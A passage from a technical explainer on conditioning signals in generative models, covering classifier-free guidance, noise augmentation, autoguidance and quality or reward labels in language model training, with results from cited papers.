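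They also fine-tuned two versions of an ordinary model, Pythia-2.8B, to write replies with a given theme. One version received a written instruction naming the theme, in both training and testing. In training, the other received a list of features that described the actual reply. In testing there was no reply yet, so a program chose the features from a description of the theme. The first version scored 1.66 out of 2 for expressing the theme, and the second scored 1.23. The mismatch between training and testing probably contributed to the difference, but a short list of features is also a cruder description than an instruction.

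### Image embeddings, captions and sizes

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. In training, a network called the decoder learns to reconstruct a picture from an embedding of that picture. At deployment, the user supplies only a caption, so a second network, the prior, generates a plausible embedding from the caption and passes it to the decoder.

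Many different pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and each has its own embedding. A network that predicted the average embedding might produce one that belongs to no real picture. The prior instead samples one embedding, which settles details that the caption leaves open. DALL-E 2 draws two samples and keeps the one that matches the caption better. This requires a second large network, and any mistake it makes about the caption passes to the decoder.

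With captions, the signal exists at deployment but takes a different form than in training. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how DALL-E 3 was trained on a mix of 95% detailed captions written by another model and 5% original human captions. Users tend to type only a few words, unlike most of the training captions, so OpenAI had GPT-4, a language model, expand each short prompt into a detailed description before passing it to the image model. Tencent took the same approach in 2025 when it released PromptEnhancer, a dedicated rewriting model for its HunyuanImage 2.1 generator.

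Rewriting is also a guess, because the language model has to invent the missing details. A user who types "a doctor" may get a doctor in a white coat, standing in a hospital corridor. If the rewriter tends to add the same details, the pictures become less varied, even if the image model could produce a wide range. The developer can fix this by changing the rewriter, without retraining the image model.

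Some signals don't have to be predicted, because the user can choose them. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) gave the image generator in *SDXL* the original height and width of every training picture. Without this input, they would have had to discard small pictures, which were 39% of their data, or let the generator learn to reproduce their blur. They tested the idea on a smaller model and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The score was 43.8 after training on large pictures only, 39.8 with all pictures and no size input, and 36.5 with all pictures and their sizes.

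A picture that doesn't exist yet has no original size, so the user or the software has to set one. A large value usually makes sense, because large values went with sharp pictures in the training data. The right value is whichever one produces the picture the user wants, so it doesn't have to be accurate in the sense of the two-source example.

### When guesses build on earlier guesses

Errors can compound when a model feeds its guess back to itself many times. *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin et al., 2026) studied this with puzzles such as Sudoku. Its model, a relative of diffusion models, starts from noise and predicts the whole solution at once. Without feeding back its guesses, the model solved 13.1% of a set of very hard Sudokus.

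The model then received its previous solution as an extra input. In training, it first made a prediction without this input, and then received either that prediction or a blank while it learned to predict the true solution. The guesses it practised on therefore came from a single round, but at deployment it revised its solution over many rounds. The share of solved puzzles rose to 32.6%, and further rounds did not increase it. The model often settled on a wrong solution and became more confident in it. Whether the solution had stopped changing predicted its correctness no better than chance.

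On a set of logic puzzles, feedback lowered the average from 62.3% to 36.9%, though results varied widely between training runs. Here the mismatch made guessing the signal worse than having none, as in the lower half of the two-source example.

The remedy was to train on guesses from later rounds. Before each training step, the model runs for a while as it would at deployment, and the result becomes the extra input. After this training, the model solved 99.2% of the hard Sudokus and 99.9% of the logic puzzles. The trial runs take extra computation, but training doesn't require tracing the error back through them.

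Huszár's objection doesn't apply to Sudoku, because each puzzle has one correct solution, which remains the right target whatever guess the model receives. In most generation tasks the right target depends on earlier choices, so a developer has to be more careful.

*SOAR* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) shows one way to do this for image generators, which remove noise in many steps and can drift off course. The method adds noise to a real picture, lets the model take one step, and mixes the result with more of the same noise. The model then learns to get back to the original picture from there. The original is still a reasonable target because the model has drifted only slightly, whereas after many steps it might be moving toward a different, equally good picture. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.70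 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It needs no scores or preferences from people, but every training picture requires additional runs of the model.

### Training on predictions

When the program guesses a signal once, the direct remedy is to train the model on guesses as well. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *GenTSE*, using recordings of two people speaking at once. Their system extracts one voice with two language models. The first predicts coarse tokens that represent the speech content, and the second uses them to predict fine tokens for the sound. In training, the second model receives the coarse tokens of the true voice, but at deployment it receives the first model's predictions.

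After ordinary training, they froze a copy of each model and used the copies' predictions as inputs for further training. The error rate, measured by comparing automatic transcripts of the extracted and true voices, fell from 21.7% to 17.2%. The same amount of further training on true tokens lowered it to 18.9%, and longer training to 18.4%. Most of the improvement came from the extra training, and using predicted inputs lowered the error rate by a further 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

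The experiment is also weaker evidence about guessed signals than its two-stage design suggests. According to the training formula, the predictions replaced each model's own earlier tokens, while the second model still received the true coarse tokens, so the test was closer to scheduled sampling. The frozen copies also saw the true earlier tokens when they made their predictions, so their mistakes were probably milder than those at deployment. Using the true tokens does keep computation low, because a frozen copy can predict all the tokens of a recording at once.

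A developer who trains the model on guesses of the signal needs those guesses to be about as accurate as the ones the model will get at deployment. A predictor is usually more accurate on the examples it was trained on, so using its guesses for those examples would teach the model to rely on it too much. One solution is to train a separate predictor on each half of the data and use it to guess the signal for the other half, which means training two predictors. If the predictor used at deployment later changes, the model will rely on it too much or too little and may need retraining.

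### Adding noise to the true signal

Adding noise to the signal during training doesn't require a predictor at that stage. Ho, Saharia and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation*, where one model generates a small picture and another enlarges it. The second model learns from real pictures that have been shrunk, but at deployment it receives generated ones with small flaws. Ho and colleagues therefore added noise or blur to the small pictures in training so that the second model would not copy every detail.

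Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RAE-AR*, applied the same idea to a model that generates pictures piece by piece, each depending on the ones before. They represented the pieces in three ways, each using the outputs of a different existing image-recognition network. Recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures the generated ones cover.

| Representation | FID without noise | FID with noise | Recall without noise | Recall with noise |
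|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.1 | 9.5 | 0.474 | 0.429 |
| SigLIP2 | 34.1 | 6.8 | 0.518 | 0.330 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 22.6 | 0.582 | 0.439 |

Noise greatly improved the pictures but made them less varied in all three cases. Too much noise also hid the useful information. With SigLIP2, the results got worse once the noise was more than 0.3 times as large as a standard random value. A developer has to find the right level by trial and error.

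Yu and colleagues also rescaled the pieces to make them easier to predict. This lowered the training loss for all three representations, but without noise it made the pictures worse for two of them. The training loss measures predictions from true inputs, so it can fall while results at deployment get worse.

Random noise is a good substitute only when it resembles the predictor's mistakes. A generated picture may well be slightly blurred, but mistaking a joke forum for an encyclopedia is a different kind of error. For labels, a developer can replace true values with wrong ones at the predictor's error rate. In the two-source example, swapping 20% of the labels has exactly the same effect as training on guesses that are 80% accurate.

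### Leaving out weak guesses, or making better ones

Condition dropout, which blanks the signal in some training examples, gives the program a third choice at deployment: leaving the signal blank. If the predictor outputs a confidence score, the program can use the guess when the score is above a threshold, which would be about 78% in the example, and omit it otherwise. Dropout leaves fewer training examples with a signal, and it doesn't by itself train the model to rely less on a wrong guess. The confidence scores also need to match the predictor's real accuracy.

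A better predictor helps without any change to the main model. Raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers the loss from 0.96 to 0.78 bits, while retraining the main model on the 80%-accurate guesses would lower it only to 0.86. Improving the predictor also keeps the signal at full strength for users who want to set it themselves. But a predictor that sees only a short prompt such as "Tim Cook" soon reaches its limit, and improving the guess further requires more information, for instance from asking the user.

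## How does classifier-free guidance use a signal that can be blanked?

A model trained with condition dropout can make two predictions from the same input, one with the signal and one with the signal blanked. The blanked prediction is a fallback when the signal is unknown, but image generators use it even when the user has supplied a signal. At each step, the generator compares the two predictions and pushes the picture further in the direction that the signal shifted the prediction. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) still describes it as the default way to make diffusion models follow a condition.

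### What a diffusion model learns

To turn noise into a picture, a diffusion model uses the score, which gives the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture would most increase its probability. The score is the gradient of the log probability density, ∇ log p(x), where x is the noisy picture. Each noise level has its own score. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean m and variance v, written N(m, v), the score is (m − x)/v, which points toward the mean and grows with the distance from it.

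Nobody has a formula for the density of real pictures, so their score can't be calculated directly. But a developer can add known noise to real pictures and train a network to predict that noise. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced the same noisy result, and the best prediction is the average noise over all of them. Reversing the sign of this average and dividing by the noise's standard deviation gives exactly the score. Fu and Wang (2026) prove in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* that learning from individual noisy pictures has the same optimum as learning from the true score, because the two losses differ only by a constant.

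### Two runs of one network

An earlier method, classifier guidance, used a second network to recognise what a noisy picture showed, and changed the picture to make the desired class more probable. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to remove this second network, partly because it had to be trained on noisy pictures, which ruled out existing classifiers. Changing a picture until a classifier recognises it also resembles an adversarial attack, which can fool the classifier without improving the picture. The usual quality measures rely on image classifiers too, so classifier guidance might have scored well by fooling them.

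Bayes' rule makes the classifier unnecessary. It states that p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x), where c is the class or caption. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes p(c), which doesn't depend on the picture:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x).

The left side is the direction a classifier would have provided. The right side is the difference between the score with the signal and the score without it, and a network trained with condition dropout can estimate both. Guidance adds γ − 1 times this difference to the ordinary conditional score:

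guided score = ∇ log p(x | c) + (γ − 1) · [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)].

The number γ is the guidance scale. At 0 the signal has no effect, at 1 the model samples conditionally as usual, and above 1 the signal's effect is exaggerated. (Ho and Salimans write w for γ − 1, so their scales are one lower than those here.) Each step runs the network twice, which doubles the computation needed to make a picture.

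Adding scores corresponds to multiplying densities, so the formula suggests that guided pictures come from the distribution

p(x | c) · (p(x | c) / p(x))^(γ−1),

rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, describe this as a tilted version of the conditional distribution. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(c | x), so the tilt favours pictures that clearly belong to the class. A dog that could easily be a wolf becomes rarer.

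### A case with exact numbers

Suppose the signal c is a random number from N(0, 1), and the "picture" x is c plus independent noise from N(0, 1). Without the signal, x follows N(0, 2). If the signal is 1, x follows N(1, 1). At a guidance scale of 3, the intended density is the conditional density cubed, divided by the square of the unconditional one. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

−3(x − 1)²/2 + 2x²/4 = −(x − 1.5)² + constant.

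This is a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. Guidance has moved the mean from 1 to 1.5, further from the unconditional mean of 0, and halved the variance.

### Why the sampler misses this target

A sampler would need the score of the intended target with the right amount of noise added at each step to draw from that target. Guidance instead combines the scores of two distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result. At a noise variance of 1, the combined score is that of N(1.8, 1.2), whereas adding the same noise to the intended target gives N(1.5, 1.5). At very high noise levels, the mean implied by the combined score approaches 3, so the early steps move samples toward a value well above the target's mean of 1.5.

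Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that the mismatch affects the final samples. They solved the equations for this example with a signal of 0, using two common samplers. One adds a little fresh noise at every step and the other is deterministic. Without guidance, both draw from the same distribution. Solving the same equations for a signal of 1 gives these results:

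| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional | 1 | 1 |
| Intended target at scale 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sampler with fresh noise, scale 3 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| Deterministic sampler, scale 3 | 2 | 0.25 |

Both samplers overshoot. The variance from the deterministic sampler is 2^(1−γ), so it halves each time the scale goes up by one.

The mismatch isn't always simply too much guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran also simulated two well-separated clusters, with a signal that identified one of them. Because the signal already determines the cluster, the intended target is almost identical to the ordinary conditional distribution. But the clusters overlap at high noise levels, so guidance still pushed the samples away from the centre of the identified cluster, and the deterministic sampler produced a lopsided distribution.

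They also found that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of the sampler with fresh noise is equivalent to two operations. The first removes some noise, as ordinary conditional sampling does. The second nudges the sample toward a tilted distribution at the current noise level, with a scale of 2γ − 1, which is 5 when the user sets γ to 3. One nudge per step isn't enough to reach that distribution, so the samples depend on the whole path.

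Jiang and Ma later derived an exact expression for the deterministic sampler. Apart from rescaling, it draws from

intended target × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) D),

where D adds up the squared difference between the two scores along the path to the finished picture, weighted by the rate at which noise enters at each level. Pictures become rarer if the two scores disagreed strongly on the way to them. If the difference is the same everywhere, as with two normal distributions of equal variance, D is the same for every picture and the sampler hits the intended target after all. The expression is hard to use for a real generator because each picture has its own path.

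*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses distributions with several components in many dimensions and links the shape of the classes to norm amplification, in which guidance makes the vectors that represent pictures too long. Jiang and Ma report a proof by Pavasovic and colleagues that guidance recovers the ordinary conditional distribution in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Yet guidance visibly changes real pictures, so either real generators are far from that limit, or much of the change comes from errors in their learned scores, which all these exact results leave out.

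### Better pictures, less variety

The image generator DiT shows how much guidance could achieve. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) tested DiT on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Precision measures how many of the generated pictures look realistic, and recall measures their variety.

| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
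| 1 (none) | 9.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 3.22 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The FID of 2.27 was a record at the time. The pictures became more realistic but covered less of the real variety.

More guidance eventually makes FID worse. In Ho and Salimans's tests on pictures 128 pixels wide, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at scale 1.3, then rose to 21.53 at scale 5. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises pictures with confidence, rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Strongly guided pictures also had oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some groups are already underrepresented in the data.

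FID compares generated pictures with real ones, so a perfect conditional model would have the best possible FID at scale 1, and any guidance would make it worse. DiT's large gain at low scales therefore suggests that guidance was correcting mistakes the model made without it. More recent generators leave less to correct. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it.

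### What makes a good blanked model

The derivation from Bayes' rule assumes that both scores are exact, but in practice the blanked prediction is usually much worse. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generator whose FID worsens from 2.56 with class labels to 11.67 without them. Predicting without a label is harder because the network has to cover every class at once, and developers usually spend only a small part of the training on it.

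Karras and colleagues argue that this weakness is one reason guidance improves pictures. Training penalises a model heavily for giving a real picture too little probability, so a model of limited size spreads its probability too widely and sometimes generates strange, broken pictures. The blanked model spreads its probability even more widely, so the difference between the two models' scores tends to point back toward the real data, apart from any effect of the class.

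A method called autoguidance separates the two effects. It takes the second prediction from a smaller or less trained version of the model. Both versions receive the same label, so guidance no longer exaggerates the label's effect, and the predictions differ mainly in quality. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, ordinary guidance removed the outliers but also left out whole branches of the data, while autoguidance kept the branches. On ImageNet, autoguidance achieved then-record FID scores of 1.01 for images 64 pixels wide and 1.25 for images 512 pixels wide. It also works for models that have no conditioning signal.

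A bad guide only helps if its errors resemble those of the main model. To test this, Karras and colleagues randomly switched off 5% of a good model's internal units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Switching off 10% in another copy gave an FID of 15.00. Guiding the first damaged model with the second brought the FID back to 2.55. Both had the same kind of damage, so guidance could use the difference between them to correct it. If two models make unrelated errors, their difference is mostly noise, and exaggerating it can make the pictures worse.

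Even for a model trained with blanks, predicting without the signal is a different task from predicting with it. Karras and colleagues point out that guidance can therefore overshoot and produce oversimplified pictures. Guidance is riskier with a model that never received blanks in training, because the difference between its two predictions would include its reaction to an unfamiliar input as well as the effect of the signal.

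Fortunately, a small share of blanks is enough. Ho and Salimans found that blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and that 50% was consistently worse. There are also ways to do without blanks:

- With only a few classes, the program can run the model once per class and combine the results into a score without a label. It should give each class a weight equal to its probability given the noisy picture.
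- *No Training, No Problem* (2024) replaces the blank with a condition chosen independently of the picture, and reports that this matches standard guidance on several existing models.
- *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gets the weaker prediction from the main model itself, by switching on its dropout layers, which randomly disable parts of the network.

### Guidance at some noise levels only

The guidance scale doesn't have to be the same at every step. Jiang and Ma describe a method by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024) that applies guidance only within a middle range of noise levels, because it is of limited use at the highest and lowest ones. Each unguided step needs only one run of the network, which saves time.

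In the example with exact numbers, the combined score overshoots the target most at the noisiest steps, so skipping guidance there can help. If the deterministic sampler uses scale 1 until the noise variance has fallen to 2, and scale 3 from then on, the samples have a mean of 1.42 and a variance of 0.44. These are much closer to the intended 1.5 and 0.5 than the 2 and 0.25 that result from guidance at every step. The example has no learning errors, so it can't show whether guidance is useful at the lowest noise levels.

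Jiang and Ma used their formula to design a smooth schedule for the guidance scale. In common diffusion models, the rate at which noise is added varies by a factor of about 100, so a constant scale gives far more weight to the noisiest steps. Their schedule compensates for this and also reduces guidance near the end, where errors in the learned scores have a larger effect. At high scales, it reduced oversaturation and gave a better balance of quality and variety in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

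### Guidance without a second run

Developers can also train a model to produce the guided result directly. One approach is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the guided output of a finished one. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, avoid the separate teacher. Normally, the network learns to predict the noise ε in a picture. They change the target to

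ε + w · (prediction with label − prediction with blank),

where both predictions come from a slowly updated copy of the network itself. Some training examples still have blank labels, because the method needs the blanked prediction during training. At deployment, one run per step is enough.

The weight w has a stronger effect than it seems to, because the copy's prediction with the label already includes the exaggeration. When training converges, the network's prediction with the label equals the true conditional prediction plus w/(1 − w) times the difference between the true conditional and unconditional predictions. This is a guidance scale of 1/(1 − w), so a weight of 0.5 gives a scale of 2.

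With this training, DiT reached an FID of 2.03, compared with 2.27 for ordinary guidance, and generated pictures twice as fast. Its recall, which measures variety, was 0.66, almost as high as the 0.67 without guidance. SiT, a closely related generator, improved from an FID of 2.06 with ordinary guidance to 1.34. The exact target of ordinary guidance can't explain why so much variety remained. Tang and colleagues suggest that sampling with two combined predictions distorts the path to the picture, and that their network learns a more direct path.

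Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, built guidance into a model that makes a picture in a single step. During training, real pictures of the desired class attract the generated pictures, and other generated pictures repel them. For guidance, Deng and colleagues add real pictures of any class to those that repel. The intended distribution is then

γ · p(x | c) − (γ − 1) · p(x),

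which subtracts densities where ordinary guidance divides them. Above a scale of 1, no model can match it exactly, because it is negative for pictures that clearly belong to other classes. The model can only move in that direction.

In this method the scale is also a conditioning signal. During training, the network receives a randomly chosen scale with each example, and at deployment the user sets the scale. Tang and colleagues offer the same option. Deng and colleagues' model reached its best FID, 1.54, at a scale of 1, which means no guidance. Higher scales worsen FID but raise the Inception Score, so users who prefer clearly recognisable pictures may want them.

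### Guidance in language models

Sanchez and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to language models, with the prompt as the signal. Their method runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two next-token predictions. An ordinary language model needs no special training for this, because text without a prompt is still ordinary text. When the signal is a label such as a control code, the prediction without it is meaningful only if some training documents had no label, which was true of MeCo but not CTRL.

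For each token y, the guided probability is proportional to p(y | x, c)^γ / p(y | x)^(γ−1), where x is now the text so far. In the earlier "Tim Cook" example, a scale of γ = 3 raises the probability of "is" from 0.9 to 0.998 with the encyclopedia label and lowers it from 0.2 to 0.01 with the forum label.

There are no noise levels here, so the program can draw each token from exactly the intended distribution. But it rescales the probabilities at every token, and the product of these rescaled probabilities generally differs from the tilted distribution over complete texts. As with pictures, guiding each step correctly therefore doesn't generally produce a sample from the target that the formula suggests.

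### A stronger signal can be a stronger mistake

Someone still has to choose the signal that guidance strengthens, and if the label is wrong, guidance makes the error worse. On an encyclopedia page with the forum label, the average loss for the word after "Tim Cook" rises from 2.12 bits without guidance to 5.94 at scale 3. Even with the right label, guidance raises the loss on encyclopedia pages from 0.47 to 0.90 bits, because a model that already predicts perfectly has no errors to correct and guidance only makes it overconfident. The same risk applies to policies guided by a label that marks an action as better than average.

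A scale below 1 can be useful when the label is only a guess, because it moves the prediction part of the way toward the one the model makes when the label is blanked. At a scale of 0.5, the probability of "is" is 0.77 with one label and 0.36 with the other. These are almost the probabilities learned by the model trained on 80%-accurate guesses, but getting them this way requires no retraining. The right scale depends on how reliable the guess is.

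## Can a language model be asked for its best text?

A developer with training text of mixed quality can score each text, put the score in front of it as a label, train a model on all the labeled texts, and request the top label at deployment. The score is an oracle signal, but no program has to guess it at deployment, because the developer can set the label to the score they want the output to have.

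Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would then draw from:

p(y | x, top) = p(y | x) · p(top | x, y) / p(top | x).

Requesting the top label multiplies each text's probability by its chance of earning that label from the scorer, divided by p(top | x), the overall chance that a continuation of the prompt x earns it. A text's own chance can't exceed 1, so its probability grows by a factor of at most 1 / p(top | x). If 90% of continuations would earn the label, no text becomes more than about 11% more likely. If only 1% would, a text can become 100 times as likely. A stricter label steers the model more strongly, but the model has fewer examples from which to learn it.

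### Why keep the bad text?

The developer could also delete everything below the top label. With unlimited data, a model trained on what remains would learn the same distribution, p(y | x, top), so keeping the rest helps only when data is limited. A rude forum post still contains ordinary grammar and perhaps some facts, which are useful for predicting polite text too. If the post is labeled, the model can learn from it and still write politely when the prompt has the top label.

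In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on small models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In one task, they used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it accordingly. The other tasks were to avoid revealing personal information and to follow a style guide for Python code.

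The models' own text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with markers. Deleting bad documents also worked well, but on the personal-information and code tasks it moved the model's predictions further from those of much larger models than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues took this as a sign of lost ability. On code, though, deletion gave the best style scores, and it was the only method that matched ordinary training on a programming test with 100 attempts per problem.

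Violation scores were also lower when the markers were introduced earlier in training. On the personal-information task, the models' text scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. The models with markers also resisted hostile prompts better, but another language model searched for such prompts over ten rounds and kept finding ones that produced worse text.

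Because the markers were part of the text, the model could generate them. It might write a polite sentence, then a "bad" marker, then an insult. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of the "bad" marker to zero. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked the "good" marker too, so only the first sentence had a marker. They had left 1% of training sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

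One limitation is that the same classifier chose the markers and graded the results, so text that fools it would count as a success in both steps.

### Asking for the top fifth

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had already used reward labels to change a finished model, GPT-2. The program samples continuations from the model, scores them, and sorts this pool into five equal groups. It then trains the model on all five, with a label for each group and a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. Next, it uses the top label to sample new continuations, adds them to the pool, and sorts everything again. The groups are relative to the pool, so the top label marks better text as the pool improves. This lets the model produce better text than the best fifth of its original output.

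In tests with 25 continuations per prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The same automatic scorer measured toxicity in these tests and provided the reward during training. Human judges compared the two methods on the same kind of prompt and rated each less toxic than the other in 12% of pairs.

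Lu and colleagues also tried training on the top group alone. Toxicity fell further, but the perplexity of the text under a larger model, a measure of how unnatural it is, rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the small top group, so here the lower groups helped keep the language fluent and varied.

Keeping bad text in the training data leaves a model that can produce it on request. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could erase the internal representations of the low labels before releasing the model. They expect this to make toxic text less likely but not impossible.

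### Ratings that a user can set

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score with seven ratings from 0 to 9, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learned to rate replies, and another, with 43 billion parameters, learned to write replies that fit a prompt and a set of ratings. For testing, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and the other ratings to 0.

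GPT-4 graded the replies to 80 questions, and the scores here are percentages of ChatGPT 3.5's. Fine-tuning on all the conversations, but without their ratings, gave 79.7%, and adding the human ratings gave 96.2%. Later steps, including a switch from human to predicted ratings, raised this to 104.2%. Dong and colleagues believe the predicted ratings helped because human raters had applied different standards. GPT-4 tends to prefer long replies, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Human judges also ranked SteerLM first, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

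Users could change the requested ratings, but the effect was sometimes small. On prompts chosen to provoke bad replies, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased measured toxicity only from 0.063 to 0.104. In the last step of the original method, the model writes replies at the highest quality setting, the rating model scores them, and the model trains on the replies labeled with those scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this doesn't explicitly force replies to match the requested ratings. It describes a second version that samples several replies to each prompt and trains the model toward those that best fit the requested ratings, according to a reward model.

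The default ratings had side effects too. When Dong and colleagues asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any. So a user who left humour at its default of 0 would get no joke, even after asking for one.

### Introspective Training

These projects mostly tried to make a model's text more pleasant. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used quality labels to make models better at mathematics and programming. An existing language model with 30 billion parameters read each document and scored its style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. It also gave an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences. The overall score became a label, from "low" to "high", that was placed in front of the document.

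The model had 7.5 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on roughly 106 billion tokens. Only documents from one mathematics collection and one code collection had labels, and these documents made up about 22% of the training tokens.

| Test | Ordinary training | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
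| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

In further experiments, the labelled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used to score the documents.

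Cui and colleagues also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already processed 12 or 18 trillion tokens. They trained it on mathematics for the first two tests below and on code for the other two.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| + ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| + labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
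| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| + ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| + labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is MBPP at 18 trillion tokens, where the model trained with labels scored 4.7 points below ordinary training and 4.3 below its own score before the further training. In mathematics at 18 trillion tokens, both kinds of further training made the model worse, but the drop was smaller with labels.

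The gains were smaller in fine-tuning on example conversations, at 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which other developers had already selected for quality. On one of these datasets, having the scoring model compare conversations in pairs instead of scoring each one alone added another 0.7 points.

### How much depends on choosing the label?

Cui and colleagues tried every label on the tests they report and kept the one that scored best, rather than simply requesting the top label. They gave the ordinary model the same options, including no label at all, so the comparison is fairly even. But because they didn't use a separate set of questions to choose the label, both scores are somewhat higher than a developer could expect on new questions.

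The paper's appendix lists the results for each label. The first four columns show results for models trained further on either mathematics or code alone, with a label on every document. The last column shows the average over eight tests after training on the mixed data, where only some documents had labels.

| Label requested | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
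| (Ordinary training) | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 | 53.1 |
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 |

A developer who had fixed the label at "high" in advance would still have gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, 9.6 on MATH and 4.9 on the mixed data, so the search can't explain these gains. For the models trained on code, however, the top label added less than one point on either test. Nearly all of their gain came from finding that "medium-low" worked better.

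The MBPP scores also depend on a change to the test. Originally, requesting "high" lowered the mixed-data model's score from 49.6 to 21.8, because the model gave its functions longer, more descriptive names that the test program couldn't find. This happened in 58% of its answers, compared with 4% when there was no label. Cui and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the test, so they added the first line of each function to the prompt. The model then scored 59.4 with the top label and 52.1 without one. But the original prompt already contained an example that called the function by its required name, so the label had made the model worse at following the prompt, which would also matter to a programmer.

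### Critiques instead of labels

A critique can carry more information than one of five labels, and users can write new critiques. Cui and colleagues trained a version of the mixed-data model with the critiques in front of the documents. At test time, they gave it a critique describing good text, such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise." This model averaged 55.7, compared with 53.1 for the version with labels.

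That advantage is hard to separate from the effect of searching for the best critique. An AI coding assistant had prepared 50 critiques from training examples, and Cui and colleagues tried all of them on the reported tests. Choosing among the same 50 raised the ordinary model's average from 46.8 to 49.6, even though it had never been trained on critiques. Compared with an ordinary model given the same options, training on critiques gained 6.1 points and training on labels gained 6.3. In the experiments on mathematics or code alone, the best label beat the best critique on three of the four tests.

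Written feedback may still be useful for qualities that no label covers. Castillo and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a model with a small set of signals has to train again to steer anything else. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, therefore used free-form feedback on replies as the condition. The resulting model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, first learns from existing replies and feedback, then improves by training further on its own replies.

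Luo and colleagues took the idea from image generators, which can follow a caption that combines things they have only seen separately. A language model trained on responses described as "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" might similarly learn how to respond to "correct and concise". A user could then request a combination that was rare or absent in training, which a fixed top label doesn't allow.

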